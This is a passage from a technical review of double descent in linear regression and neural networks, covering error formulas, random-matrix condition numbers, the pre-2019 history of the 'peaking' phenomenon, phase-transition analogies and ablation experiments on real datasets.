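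$$R_p\,\frac{n-1}{n-1-p}\quad\text{for } p\le n-2,$$

$$\|\beta^*_{\text{used}}\|^2\Big(1-\frac np\Big)+R_p\,\frac{p-1}{p-n-1}\quad\text{for } p\ge n+2.$$

They plot it for n = 40, D = 100, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. In one version, the model takes up the features in random order, so each adds on average 1% of the signal. In the other, the squared coefficients are proportional to 1/j² and the model takes the strongest first. That requires knowing the truth in advance, and they call it "prescient" selection. The formulas give these values:

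| Features used, p | Random order | Strongest first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.44 |
| 14 | 1.40 | 0.119 |
| 30 | 3.21 | 0.23 |
| 38 | 25.7 | 1.94 |
| 39 to 41 | infinite | infinite |
| 42 | 25.4 | 2.03 |
| 53 | 2.34 | 0.440 |
| 80 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

When features are added in random order, the error rises from the first feature, so there is no first descent. The first feature removes 0.01 of the residual error, but estimating its coefficient from 40 examples adds about 0.027. The trade-off gets worse as p approaches 40, so the best model below the threshold has no features. The error peaks at the threshold and then falls steadily in a second descent. It drops below its starting value at p = 73 and is lowest with all 100 features.

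When the strongest features are added first, the curve shows the full double-descent shape. The first feature captures 61% of the signal and cuts the error from 1.04 to 0.44. The error reaches its minimum of 0.119 at p = 14 and is almost the same at p = 13. After the peak, it falls to a second minimum of 0.440 at p = 53, then rises to 0.667. The features after the 53rd hold only about half a percent of the signal, while the share of the used coefficients that the minimum-norm solution loses, 1 − 40/p, grows from 25% to 60%. The second minimum is well above the first and even very slightly above the error of the one-feature model.

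The multiplier near the peak is the same for both orders, 39 at p = 38, because it depends only on n and p. It multiplies a residual error of 0.66 when features are added in random order and 0.05 when the strongest are added first. The peak is generic in this model, but whether there is a first descent, and which side of the threshold has the best model, depends on how the signal is spread over the features and the order in which they are added. As with Trefethen's polynomials, the peak does not require noise. With σ² = 0, the error still diverges at p = 40 because the model omits features that carry signal.

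Belkin, Hsu and Xu argue that much of machine learning is closer to the random-order case, since features are plentiful and individually too weak to rank, while a scientist who picks variables carefully is closer to the prescient case. In random order, the full model has the lowest error if the signal-to-noise ratio r²/σ² exceeds D/(D − n − 1). This condition is mild, since the threshold here is 1.7 and the example has a ratio of 25. However, it only compares models that add features in random order. If someone can tell which features matter, a model using 14 of them has less than a fifth of the error of the model using all 100 features.

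Ullah and Welsh (2024), in *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models*, ran a related experiment with 50 examples. They first added the predictors that truly affected the target, then predictors of pure noise. A second descent appeared every time. The best model was below the threshold with 25 true predictors and above it with 75. They also prove that as the number of noise predictors goes to infinity, the estimated coefficients shrink to zero and the error returns to that of a model with no predictors. In their set-up, the error must therefore fall from its peak even when every additional predictor is useless, so the descent alone is not evidence that the larger model has learned more.

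Hastie and colleagues model the same trade-off smoothly, with $(1+\gamma)^{-a}$ as the share of the signal outside the model. A large a means that the first features hold most of the signal. For r² = 5, σ² = 1 and a = 5, the excess error is lowest near γ = 0.4, at about 2.2, and never falls below about 3.5 past the threshold. If a is 1 instead, no model below the threshold beats predicting zero, and the best model overall has more than five times as many parameters as examples. Its excess error is 4.62, compared with 5 for predicting zero, so the minimum has moved to the overparameterised side mostly because the small models do much worse.

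### When more data hurt

The threshold is at p = n, so a researcher can also reach it by holding p fixed and adding examples. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, took p = 1,000 Gaussian inputs, r² = 1 and σ = 0.1, and increased n from few examples to more than 1,000. (Nakkiran's γ is n/p, the inverse of the one used here.) The excess error below n = 1,000 is approximately

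$$\Big(1-\frac{n}{1000}\Big)+0.01\cdot\frac{n}{1000-n}.$$

The excess error falls from 1 with no data to 0.19 at n = 900, then rises back to 1.0 at n = 990, where the model does no better than it would with no data. Discarding 90 of those 990 examples would cut the excess error by four fifths. The error diverges at n = 1,000 and then falls again, returning to 0.19 at about n = 1,053.

The first term falls by 0.001 with every example, since each one covers a new direction of the true coefficients. The second term grows because each new input tends to lie closer to the space the earlier inputs span. Let T be the sum of $1/d_j^2$ for n examples. Nakkiran shows that a new input x adds $(1+\|(X^\top)^+x\|^2)/h^2$ to T, where h is the distance from x to that space. On average the numerator is 1 + T, and h² is about p − n, the number of directions still uncovered, so T grows by roughly (1 + T)/(p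 − n) per example. Treating this as a differential equation gives T = n/(p − n), which agrees with the Marchenko–Pastur calculation.

At n = 900, T is 9 and the next example adds 10/100 = 0.1 to it. Multiplied by the noise variance of 0.01, this increase adds 0.001 to the error. The first term falls by the same amount, so the error is at its minimum here. At n = 990, T is 99, and the next example adds 0.1 to the error through the noise term but lowers the first term by only 0.001.

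Nakkiran divides bias and variance differently from the derivation above, averaging over the training inputs as well as the noise. The bias is then r²(1 − n/p)², and the rest of the signal that the fit misses counts as variance. The sum is the same, but a statement such as "the variance causes the peak" depends on what one averages over. Under either definition, the noise term is the part that diverges in this model.

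These results describe averages. *More Data Can Hurt* shows individual trials beside the mean of 50 trials, and *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) derives the distribution of the error around its limit. With confidence intervals for two sample sizes, one can check whether the larger sample gives a worse fit or the difference could be due to chance.

Ullah and Welsh found double descent even when they kept the number of predictors fixed and added fake data, with random inputs and a target of zero. The error ended at the level of predicting zero. A large number m of such rows adds roughly m to every squared singular value, so together they act like a ridge penalty of about m. Ullah and Welsh conclude that shrinkage produces the second descent and that extra parameters are only one way of getting it. I would add that near the threshold, the choice of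 estimator matters more than the amount of data, because the harm from extra examples comes from using the unpenalised fit.

### Correlated inputs and effective degrees of freedom

Independent inputs with equal variances are convenient for proofs but uncommon in data. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) restates the Gaussian result as a well-known theorem and notes that such white-noise features often have little practical use. Real inputs vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Let $s_1,\dots,s_p$ be the eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix of the inputs, which are their variances along its principal directions. The general formula uses two counts of directions:

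$$\mathrm{df}_1(\kappa)=\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{s_i}{s_i+\kappa},\qquad \mathrm{df}_2(\kappa)=\sum_{i=1}^{p}\Big(\frac{s_i}{s_i+\kappa}\Big)^2 .$$

Both are effective degrees of freedom. A direction whose variance is far above κ counts as almost 1, and a direction far below κ counts as almost 0. Squaring makes df₂ the smaller of the two, since it discounts the partly used directions more heavily. The number κ is a positive solution of the self-consistent equation

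$$\kappa\Big(1-\frac{\mathrm{df}_1(\kappa)}{n}\Big)=\frac{\lambda}{n},$$

with κ appearing on its own and inside df₁. (Bach divides the squared loss by n and so writes λ on the right.) In the limit of large n and p, the variance of ridge regression is then

$$\text{variance}\;=\;\sigma^2\,\frac{\mathrm{df}_2(\kappa)}{n-\mathrm{df}_2(\kappa)} .$$

If the sample covariance matched the true one, ridge regression would shrink each direction by the factor $s_i/(s_i+\lambda/n)$. The equation shows that on a random sample it behaves on average as if the penalty were κ, which is always larger than $\lambda/n$. Bach calls the difference self-induced regularisation. In *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) use a term from physics and say that the noise in the sample covariance "renormalizes" the ridge. They derive model-wise and sample-wise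 double descent from this one effect.

As λ goes to zero, the solution κ depends on whether p is below or above n. When p < n, κ also goes to zero and each direction contributes 1 to df₂, so df₂ = p and the variance is σ²p/(n − p), regardless of the correlations between the inputs. When p > n, κ stays positive and satisfies df₁(κ) = n, so an unpenalised fit behaves as if it had a penalty. At p = n, κ is zero and df₂ = n, so the variance's denominator, n − df₂, is zero.

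When the variances all equal 1, the condition df₁ = n gives κ = γ − 1 and df₂ = n/γ, so the variance term is again σ²/(γ − 1). The formula also quantifies the effect of ridge at the peak. For p = n and λ = n/100, κ is about 0.105, roughly the square root of λ/n. The variance term is then 4.5σ² and the bias term is 0.05r². With r² = 1 and σ² = 0.04, the excess error at the threshold is 0.23.

A very large model can work well when its inputs have unequal variances. Suppose 100 examples have 5,050 inputs, of which 50 are strong with variance 10 and 5,000 are weak with variance 0.01, and only the strong ones affect the target. Solving df₁(κ) = 100 gives κ ≈ 0.91. At this κ, the strong directions count almost fully and the weak ones hardly at all, so df₂ is about 43 and the variance is 0.74σ². The bias, from the matching formula in Bach, is about 1.2% of the signal. Least squares on the 50 strong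 inputs alone would have a variance of σ² and no bias, but it requires knowing which inputs are strong. The minimum-norm fit with all 5,050 inputs has nearly as little error, or less when the noise is large, because the weak inputs together act as a mild ridge penalty on the strong ones. With equal variances and the same n and p, the minimum-norm fit would lose 98% of the signal.

Past the threshold, the harm from noise depends on how far df₂ falls below n. If the input variances decay as a power law, $s_i\propto i^{-\alpha}$ with α above 1, and p is very large, then df₂ is n(1 − 1/α) and the noise contributes a variance of σ²(α − 1), which is finite but does not shrink with more data. The noise term can vanish only if df₂ is a negligible fraction of n, which requires a special spectrum with very many weak directions. Power laws fall outside the assumptions of Bach's theorem, though the formulas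 matched his simulations.

Hastie and colleagues describe a case where the error keeps falling as inputs are added past the threshold, and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many inputs. A few hidden variables determine the target, and each input is a noisy measurement of a combination of them. Each new input adds information about the same hidden variables, so with enough inputs the measurement noise averages out. As in the equal-variance model, the inputs are random and the fit is minimum-norm regression, but here the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, and the signal lies along the directions of greatest variance.

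Bach's random projections put these pieces together on a single fixed problem. The inputs have D correlated variables, and the model fits p random combinations of them. Below the threshold, more combinations let the model capture more of the signal, while the factor n/(n − p) magnifies whatever it still misses. The bias can therefore have a U shape of its own, before any noise comes in. Above the threshold, the excess error is

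$$A+B\,\frac{n}{p-n},$$

where neither A nor B depends on p. A is the excess error of the minimum-norm fit on all D variables, and B is the noise plus a share of the signal. The second descent is thus certain for any covariance and any true coefficients that meet the assumptions, and it always has the same shape. Whether A is lower than the bottom of the first descent depends on the spectrum, the noise and the direction of the true coefficients.

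## The condition number of a random matrix, and the claim that the peak was already known

In the derivation of the peak, the targets only supply an error that the small singular values magnify. The singular values depend on the inputs alone. A critic can therefore argue that double descent is a fact about matrices and has little to do with learning. Poggio, Kur and Banburski (2020), in *Double descent in the condition number*, give the simplest version of this argument, using random matrices and no learning task.

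### A peak without any targets

The condition number of a matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest non-zero one. Alan Turing introduced it in 1948 to measure how much errors in the data of a system of equations affect its solution. If the system has an exact solution, a condition number of 38 means that a 1% error in the data can cause an error of up to 38% in the solution.

For an n × p matrix of independent random entries, the condition number is highest at p = n. The proof needs only the two ends of the Marchenko–Pastur law, which put the condition number of a large matrix at

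$$\frac{1+\sqrt\gamma}{|1-\sqrt\gamma|}.$$

The limiting condition number is about 1.9 at γ = 0.1, 5.8 at γ = 0.5 and 38 at γ = 0.9, and is the same at γ and 1/γ. At γ = 1 the limit is infinite. For a finite square matrix, the estimate of the smallest singular value that Poggio and colleagues quote implies a condition number of roughly 4n, or about 400 for a 100 × 100 matrix. They call the observation that the condition number peaks for square matrices "known but surprisingly little quoted" and cite a textbook theorem.

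Poggio and colleagues also extend the argument to kernel machines, which work with an n × n matrix of similarities between training examples. Noureddine El Karoui proved that when the inputs are random and high-dimensional, a smooth kernel matrix behaves like a weighted sum of $XX^\top$, a matrix of ones and the identity matrix. Poggio and colleagues conclude that the spectrum again follows Marchenko–Pastur, and they plot a Gaussian kernel whose condition number peaks in the same way. The horizontal axis is now the number of input variables, since a kernel machine has no parameter count that grows with that number. The identity matrix adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, as a ridge penalty does, so the peak is flatter for a strongly curved kernel.

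The strongest form of the spectral critique is that the condition number of a random matrix already peaks where test error does, at p = n, before anyone has chosen a target, a test set or a fitting method. But the curve of condition numbers has only one descent. It starts at 1, the lowest possible value, when the matrix has a single column, then rises to the peak and falls. The first descent in test error depends on the target, and the spectrum of the inputs contains no information about the target. The spectrum also doesn't determine whether the error past the peak ends up below the first minimum.

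### From condition number to test error

Poggio and colleagues say only that the condition number behaves similarly to the test error. The two can differ in several ways.

The condition number depends only on the largest and smallest singular values, while the variance of the fitted coefficients depends on all of them. Suppose a matrix has 100 singular values, the largest 10 and the smallest 0.1, so its condition number is 100. If 99 of them equal 10 and one equals 0.1, the sum of $1/d_j^2$ is about 101. If half equal 10 and half equal 0.1, the sum is about 5,000, and the same noise produces about fifty times as much variance in the coefficients.

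A high condition number can also be harmless. Recording one input in millimetres instead of metres makes its column a thousand times longer and can raise the condition number about a thousandfold. Below the threshold, the predictions of unpenalised least squares don't change, because that input's coefficient shrinks by the same factor.

A high condition number produces a peak in test error only if there is residual error to magnify. If the targets are exactly Xβ*, the only exact fit at p = n is β* itself, so the test error is zero where the condition number is highest. For the Gaussian model with every relevant feature included, the error stays at zero up to the threshold and then rises as r²(1 − 1/γ), with no peak, although the matrices are the same as before.

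In their random-feature models, Liu and Flanigan varied the normalisation of the data, the scale of the features and the scale of the random first layer. The condition number peaked at p = n in every setting, including those where the test error had no peak. The settings with the worst conditioning had the weakest error peaks.

This makes sense for a model trained in small steps. Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, solved the case of a linear model trained by gradient descent. After training time t, the noise along a direction with eigenvalue ℓ contributes an error proportional to

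$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\ell}\big(1-e^{-\ell t}\big)^2 .$$

For ℓ = 0.01, the factor multiplying σ² is about 0.9 at t = 10 and approaches its final value of 100 only after t passes several hundred. A direction with a tiny eigenvalue eventually adds the most error, but it is also learned the most slowly. Worse conditioning therefore delays the peak, which explains why longer training brought it back in Liu and Flanigan's experiments. Their rule is that double descent appears only if the optimiser reaches a low enough training loss.

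Counting columns can also give the wrong location for the peak. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) describes linear regressions in which several redundant features follow each independent one. When one in every three features is independent, the peak moves from n features to 3n, where the rank of the matrix reaches n.

### The same curve before 2019

Trefethen asked whether anyone had joined the two halves of the curve before 2019. Several people had, for minimum-norm regression in general. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the curve back to 1989, when Vallet, Cailton and Refregier trained classifiers by minimum-norm regression on artificial data. The classifiers' error fell, rose and fell again as the number of training examples grew, and the three researchers also showed that regularisation helped. A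 year later Opper, Kinzel and two co-workers supplied the first theory. They proved that in certain settings, as the number of inputs goes to infinity, the pseudo-inverse solution improves as soon as n/p moves away from 1 in either direction.

Other physicists studied the spectrum to find out how long a simple network takes to learn. In *Eigenvalues of covariance matrices*, Le Cun, Kanter and Solla (1991) calculated the eigenvalue distribution of matrices built from random vectors. In the linear unit they analysed, the covariance matrix of the inputs sets the curvature of the training loss, so small eigenvalues mean slow learning. They used the result to explain why training is faster when the inputs are centred on zero. In *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, Krogh and Hertz (1991) proved that weight decay, a ridge penalty applied during training, picks the smallest weight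 vector that solves the problem in a linear network. They also proved that it suppresses some of the effect of noise in the targets if the penalty is the right size. The small eigenvalues, the minimum-norm solution and weight decay were therefore all in the literature by 1991, though not in one paper.

In the late 1990s the curve appeared in pattern recognition, where it became known as "peaking". The classifier studied there was the pseudo-Fisher linear discriminant, which is equivalent to minimum-norm regression on the class labels. Raudys and Duin analysed it in 1998, and *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) summarises an approximate split of its error into three parts: the quality of the estimated class means, the loss of dimensions through the pseudo-inverse, and the quality of the estimated eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Also in 1998, Skurichina and Duin improved a classifier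 at p = n by adding pure-noise features, which moved it past the peak. In 2000 Duin plotted error against the number of features on real data, and Loog and colleagues invite readers to compare those figures with the 2019 ones. Krijthe and Loog later found that unlabelled data could regularise this classifier but could also make the peak worse.

The nearest predecessor is a 2017 preprint by Advani and Saxe, an early version of the paper with Sompolinsky. It connects the Marchenko–Pastur law to the error curve and then goes beyond linear models. They trained a "student" network on examples generated by a fixed "teacher" network. Overtraining was worst when the student's size matched the number of examples, and it lessened when the student was smaller or larger. With early stopping, the error kept falling as the student grew, even after its hidden units outnumbered the training examples. Advani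 and colleagues saw the same qualitative behaviour in simulations on MNIST. These results cover a large part of what Belkin and colleagues reported in 2019, including the claim that larger networks can be better.

### The letters in PNAS and the word "artifact"

Loog and colleagues published their history as a letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), which had published the 2019 paper. They object to the statement that earlier researchers had overlooked the pattern. They also say that the 2019 findings go "significantly" beyond minimum-norm regression, citing the results for two-layer networks and random forests. The one-page answer, *REPLY TO LOOG ET AL* (2020), is subtitled "Looking beyond the peaking phenomenon".

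The random-order regression of Belkin, Hsu and Xu had its lowest error in the second descent, beyond the peak. Breiman and Freedman had already studied the same Gaussian model, but only for p much smaller than n. Statisticians were familiar with the model but not with the part of its error curve beyond the peak.

The peak was known before the 2019 work. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) says that the 2019 work "rediscovered" it and restated it in the language of bias and variance. This history doesn't establish whether the second descent explains the success of large networks, because a regression on artificial data can show an identical curve for reasons that don't apply to those networks. The random-order and strongest-first examples share a peak, but their best models are on opposite sides of it.

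Critics who call the peak an "artifact" may mean any of three things, and each calls for different evidence.

They may mean that the fitting rule creates the peak. We can test this by changing the rule while keeping the data and features fixed. For linear regression they are right, since a ridge penalty or early stopping can remove the peak. Loog and colleagues also point to the linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Its error showed no peak in the experiments of Duin and Skurichina, and Opper's group and others derived the same result for a closely related classifier, the perceptron of optimal stability. Such a classifier only has to put each example on the correct side of a boundary. At p = n many boundaries usually do that, so the rule can still select among them, whereas least squares has only one solution. But an effect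 caused by the estimator still reduces accuracy, as in Nakkiran's regression just below the threshold.

Another objection is that the fitted models and their errors are correct, but the choice of horizontal axis makes them look like a double descent. This objection matters most for trees and boosting. It is weak against Vallet's 1989 curve and Nakkiran's, because their horizontal axis is the number of training examples, which requires no theory of model complexity.

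The remaining charge is that the peak has no practical consequence, and Liu and Flanigan come close to making it. They point out that the peak requires very long training and that people choose their settings on held-out data, and they conclude that ordinary practice already removes it. This is a claim about how people work, so the spectrum of a random matrix can neither support nor refute it. It is plausible for neural networks, but it was less true of pattern recognition in the 1990s, when researchers used the pseudo-inverse on small samples and saw the peak in real data.

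### In what sense the threshold is a phase transition

Physicists often describe the interpolation threshold as a phase transition, an abrupt change in a system's behaviour at a critical value, as when water freezes. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) lists it in a table of analogies as a critical point where the estimator's variance diverges.

For linear regression, the comparison to a phase transition is more than an analogy. The gap between zero and the smallest non-zero eigenvalue is $(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2$, which shrinks to zero at γ = 1 and grows again beyond it. The gap closes completely only in the limit of infinite n and p, because a finite Gaussian matrix with p = n has no zero eigenvalue, with probability one. Any positive ridge penalty also keeps the variance finite. The transition is therefore sharp only at infinite size and zero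 penalty, much as a magnet's transition is sharp only in an infinite sample with no external field.

Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, work this out with the methods physicists use for critical points. Their model is linear regression on Gaussian inputs, trained by stochastic gradient descent from any starting point. Near the threshold they find

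$$\text{test error}\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{|1-\gamma|},\qquad \text{time to settle}\propto\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The critical exponents are 1 for the error and 2 for the training time needed for it to settle. Moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 therefore multiplies the error by ten and the training time by a hundred. At γ = 1 the error never settles and grows with the square root of the training time, so training a hundred times longer makes it ten times larger. These rates help explain why short training hides the peak.

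Both exponents also follow from the Marchenko–Pastur law. The first exponent follows because the average inverse eigenvalue grows like 1/|1 − γ|. The second follows because the smallest eigenvalue is about (1 − γ)²/4 near the threshold, and gradient descent needs a time of about 1/ℓ to fit a direction with eigenvalue ℓ. To this extent the field theory restates the spectral account, but it also gives the full course of the error over time. When Li and Goldenfeld rescale the time and error axes, the error curves for every γ near 1 collapse onto one function.

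They treat the ridge penalty as what smooths the transition. The height of the peak is proportional to $1/\sqrt\lambda$, so a penalty one hundredth as large gives a peak ten times as high, and the peak also moves slightly towards smaller models. At p = n and λ = n/100, their leading-order formula gives a test error of 5σ². The calculation with effective degrees of freedom gave a variance of 4.5σ², or 5.5σ² with the noise in the new target, so the two methods agree well.

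The "broken ergodicity" in their title concerns memory. An ergodic system eventually forgets where it started. Below the threshold the coefficients do forget, because the data determine every direction. Above it, a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the directions never receives any training signal, and the starting values there persist forever. At γ = 2 that is half of them. Advani and colleagues had called these directions a frozen subspace. If w is the squared length of the starting coefficients, the final test error is

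$$\Big(1-\frac1\gamma\Big)(r^2+w)+\sigma^2\,\frac{\gamma}{\gamma-1}.$$

With w = 0, this is the earlier result for the minimum-norm solution, plus the noise σ² in the new target. A large random starting point makes the fit worse, and longer training can't correct it.

Li and Goldenfeld compare the persistent memory to the current that flows without resistance in a superconductor, and present this memory as the reason very large networks generalise well. Their own formula only weakly supports this. As in the earlier curve, only the noise term decreases past the threshold, and the error at very large γ is at least as high as the error from predicting zero. The theory explains why the error falls after the peak, but not why a very large network should beat a well-chosen small one.

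The jamming analogy starts from neural networks instead. Loose particles packed into a box become a rigid solid at the density where they can no longer avoid touching. In *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018) match the particles' positions to a network's parameters, pairs of particles to training examples, and the energy of the packing to the training loss. Density corresponds to n/p. The match is closest for the squared hinge loss, ½ max(0, 1 − yf)², where y is a label of 1 or −1 and f is the network's output. This loss is zero once an example is on the correct side with a margin of 1, just as particles that don't touch exert no force on each other. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, which makes the transition less sharp.

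Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, use the analogy to bound the threshold. Gradient descent can get stuck at a positive loss only if enough unsatisfied examples block the directions in which the loss would otherwise curve downwards. In networks with ReLU units, they estimate that about half of all directions curve downwards and that kinks in the network's function block up to about a quarter of all directions. Unsatisfied examples must block the rest, which takes at least p/4 of them. There are only n examples, so training can fail only when p is at most about 4n. At the threshold, the number of unsatisfied examples should drop abruptly from a finite fraction of p to zero, and it does in their experiments.

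Least squares with noisy targets has a similar jump. It misses all n examples while p is below n and none once p reaches n, so the ratio of missed examples to parameters is 1 just before the threshold. Spheres also jam at a ratio of 1. Geiger and colleagues find a lower ratio for deep networks, as for ellipses, and conclude that deep networks and ellipses jam in the same way.

Spigler and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. As the networks grew, test error fell, rose to a cusp at the threshold and then declined slowly. The cusps for three training-set sizes lined up when network size was divided by the threshold for each training-set size. Early stopping erased the cusp. The threshold differed from p = n. It grew in proportion to n for random data, but for MNIST it was much lower and grew more slowly, which fits the earlier finding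 that ten hidden units could be enough to fit 60,000 digits.

The error peaked for these networks, which used a hinge loss, but not for the support vector machine, which also uses one. This is probably because the two methods arrive at different exact fits. A support vector machine maximizes the margin, while gradient descent on the squared hinge loss stops once every example clears a fixed margin. *The Shape of Learning Curves* also cites linear models with this loss whose error peaks, typically at fewer features than examples.

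Jamming predicts roughly where a network becomes able to fit its data, but the counting argument doesn't give the height of the cusp. In later work, Spigler and colleagues attribute the height to a norm of the network's output that diverges at the threshold. This resembles the growth of the coefficients in linear regression, but the resemblance isn't enough to establish universality, which in physics means that different systems share the same critical exponents. Li and Goldenfeld think their scaling is likely to extend to other architectures, perhaps in several classes with different exponents. They know of no demonstration of this, and suggest random-feature models as a natural place to look.

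## Real datasets: removing the causes of the peak one at a time

The calculation of the peak's height assumed random inputs, but the columns of a real table are rarely independent and often far from Gaussian. In the 2023 workshop paper *Divergence at the Interpolation Threshold*, Schaeffer, Robertson and colleagues checked whether small singular values and residual error also produce the peak in ordinary data. They fitted unpenalised linear regressions to three public datasets and then removed the suspected causes one at a time. The same group's tutorial on ICLR Blogposts describes these experiments in more detail.

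### Three public datasets and a synthetic one

The three real datasets are California Housing (house prices by district), Diabetes (disease progression in a group of patients) and the World Health Organization's Life Expectancy data. Schaeffer and colleagues chose them because they were easy to download. The fourth dataset is synthetic. A "teacher" model generates the targets, and a "student" regression is fitted to them.

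In ordinary linear regression, the number of parameters, p, is the number of input columns, so the experiments kept the columns fixed and varied the number of training examples, n. In all four datasets, test error spiked at n = p, and the smallest non-zero singular value was lowest near the same point.

Schaeffer and colleagues treat varying n as equivalent to varying p. That is reasonable for the position of the peak, which depends on the ratio of the two, but not for the rest of the curve. With fixed columns, the best linear model and its residual error don't change with n, so these curves can't show the first descent of a growing model, in which added features capture more of the target.

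### The error as a sum over directions

Let x be a new input and e the residual errors on the training examples. The gap between the fitted model's prediction and that of the best linear model is

$$x^\top\hat\beta-x^\top\beta^*=\sum_{d_j>0}\frac{1}{d_j}\,(x^\top v_j)\,(u_j^\top e)\;-\;x^\top(I-X^+X)\beta^* .$$

Each term in the sum is a product of three factors. The inverse singular value $1/d_j$ is the magnification along direction $v_j$. The factor $x^\top v_j$ is the new input's component along that direction, and $u_j^\top e$ is the part of the residual error that is fitted as if it were signal along $v_j$.

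For example, if the singular value is 0.02, the new input's component is 1, and the residual's component is 0.3, that direction adds 50 × 1 × 0.3 = 15 to the prediction error. Raising the singular value to 2 cuts the contribution to 0.15, and so does shrinking the new input's component to 0.01. With no residual error along $u_j$, the contribution is zero. A large error therefore requires a small singular value and a residual error along $u_j$, which together make the fitted coefficient badly wrong, and a new input with a large enough component for that coefficient to affect the prediction.

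The last term is the bias from uncovered directions, which is zero below the threshold if no column is a combination of the others.

This formula is an identity that holds however the data arose, so deleting a term necessarily removes its contribution. The experiments on real data test whether these terms are large enough to account for the observed peak.

### Three ablations

An ablation removes one component of a system to see what depends on it. To ablate the first factor, Schaeffer and colleagues set every singular value below a cutoff to zero, so that the pseudo-inverse leaves out those directions instead of dividing by tiny numbers. They tried a range of cutoffs. Trefethen describes the same operation as a standard step in computing a pseudo-inverse, where it removes only numerically negligible values. A higher cutoff also discards directions that carry some real information.

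To remove the second factor, they kept the fit unchanged and projected each test input onto the leading singular directions of the training data. The projection has to leave out the weak directions because the training inputs normally span the whole space at n = p, and projecting onto all of it would change nothing.

For the third, they fitted a linear model to the entire dataset and replaced every target, in both training and test data, with that model's prediction. The targets were then an exact linear function of the inputs, with no residual error.

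With exactly linear targets, the peak disappeared. The other two ablations reduced or removed it, and Schaeffer and colleagues write that each ablation "partially or wholly" prevents the divergence. The first version of the ICLR Blogposts tutorial stated, without this qualification, that removing any of the three factors prevents double descent.

The first two ablations are less independent than they look. If both keep the same k directions, the first computes

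$$\sum_{j\le k}\frac{1}{d_j}\,(x^\top v_j)\,(u_j^\top y)$$

as its prediction, and so does the second. It makes no difference whether the analyst drops a weak direction from the fit or from the test input. Together they show that the weak directions cause the peak, while the third ablation shows that those directions do harm only when there is residual error to magnify.

The tutorial also strengthens these factors to see whether test error rises. Pushing test inputs along the directions with the smallest singular values increased test error drastically. Shifting the residual errors towards the matching directions $u_j$ raised it by one to three orders of magnitude, while training error stayed the same. These results show that the factors can raise test error as well as lower it, and that the increase can't be detected from training error.

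### Misfit can replace noise

ICLR Blogposts lists noise, a model of the wrong type and missing inputs as possible sources of residual error. All three enter the formula in the same way, so a peak can occur without noise.

Experiments on the real datasets can't separate these sources. Nobody knows how much of the residual error in house prices is noise and how much comes from a linear model being too simple, and the third ablation removes both at once. Trefethen's noise-free polynomials are better evidence that misfit alone can produce a peak. Schaeffer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a peak that other researchers found, without label noise, in small autoencoders (networks trained to reproduce their input).

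### What remains after removing the peak

The tutorial uses "double descent" to mean only the divergence at the threshold, and leaves aside whether overparameterised models predict well. The distinction matters because, in its results with fewer examples than parameters, test error was low for California Housing, Diabetes and the synthetic data but stayed high for Life Expectancy.

The difference comes from the bias term. The minimum-norm model in effect replaces a new input x with its projection $\hat x$ onto the space that the training inputs span, and the resulting error is $(\hat x-x)^\top\beta^*$. This error is small if the projection preserves the parts of x that the best model uses, and large otherwise. Because none of the three factors appears in this term, the ablations explain the peak but not how low the error falls on the overparameterised side.

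The experiments also don't test neural networks. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that their account extends to certain infinitely wide networks, which behave like linear regression on a fixed set of features. But an ordinary network's features change during training, so there is no fixed matrix from which an experimenter could remove the small singular values.

### Generalised aliasing

Transtrum, Hart and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized aliasing explains double descent and informs model design*, start from signal processing. If a signal is sampled at ten equally spaced points, a wave that completes 11 cycles over the interval has exactly the same values at those points as a wave that completes one. Fitting a model that contains only slow waves will therefore add the fast wave's strength to that of a slow one, an effect engineers call aliasing.

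To generalise the idea, they write the whole target, including its noise, as a combination of a complete set of functions. The model uses p of these functions and omits the rest. Let X hold the values of the used functions at the training points and Z those of the omitted ones, with true coefficients β and θ. The squared error in the coefficients, counting the omitted ones as estimated at zero, is

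$$\|(I-X^+X)\beta\|^2+\|X^+Z\theta\|^2+\|\theta\|^2 .$$

They call these terms data insufficiency, generalised aliasing and model insufficiency. As the model grows, data insufficiency never decreases and model insufficiency never increases, so any peak has to come from aliasing.

Generalised aliasing and Schaeffer and colleagues' formula describe the same mechanism. The product Zθ corresponds to the residual error e in the formula, and X⁺ divides it by the singular values. Generalised aliasing thus contains two of the formula's three factors, the inverse singular value and the residual's component. The third, the new input's component, enters only when coefficient errors turn into prediction errors.

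The aliasing account also extends McKelvey's rule about added columns. A new column of X can't raise the smallest non-zero singular value unless it is a combination of the earlier columns, in which case it can't lower it. For random columns, the change from the first kind to the second comes at p = n, as before. In structured problems the two kinds can alternate, and the error can peak several times before the model has as many parameters as examples.

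The preprint version, *eGAD! double descent is explained by Generalized Aliasing Decomposition* (2024), tests the idea on several problems. With random features and 1,000 training images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, the usual single peak appeared at 1,000 parameters. Transtrum and colleagues also approximated the solution of u″ = x on an interval, with u = 0 at both ends, by requiring a sum of sine waves to satisfy the equation at 32 points. With equally spaced points there was no peak, and the error was lowest at the threshold. Small random shifts in the points produced a peak at the threshold, and the best model was then smaller. The equation and the sine waves were the same in both cases, so the placement of the points caused the peak.

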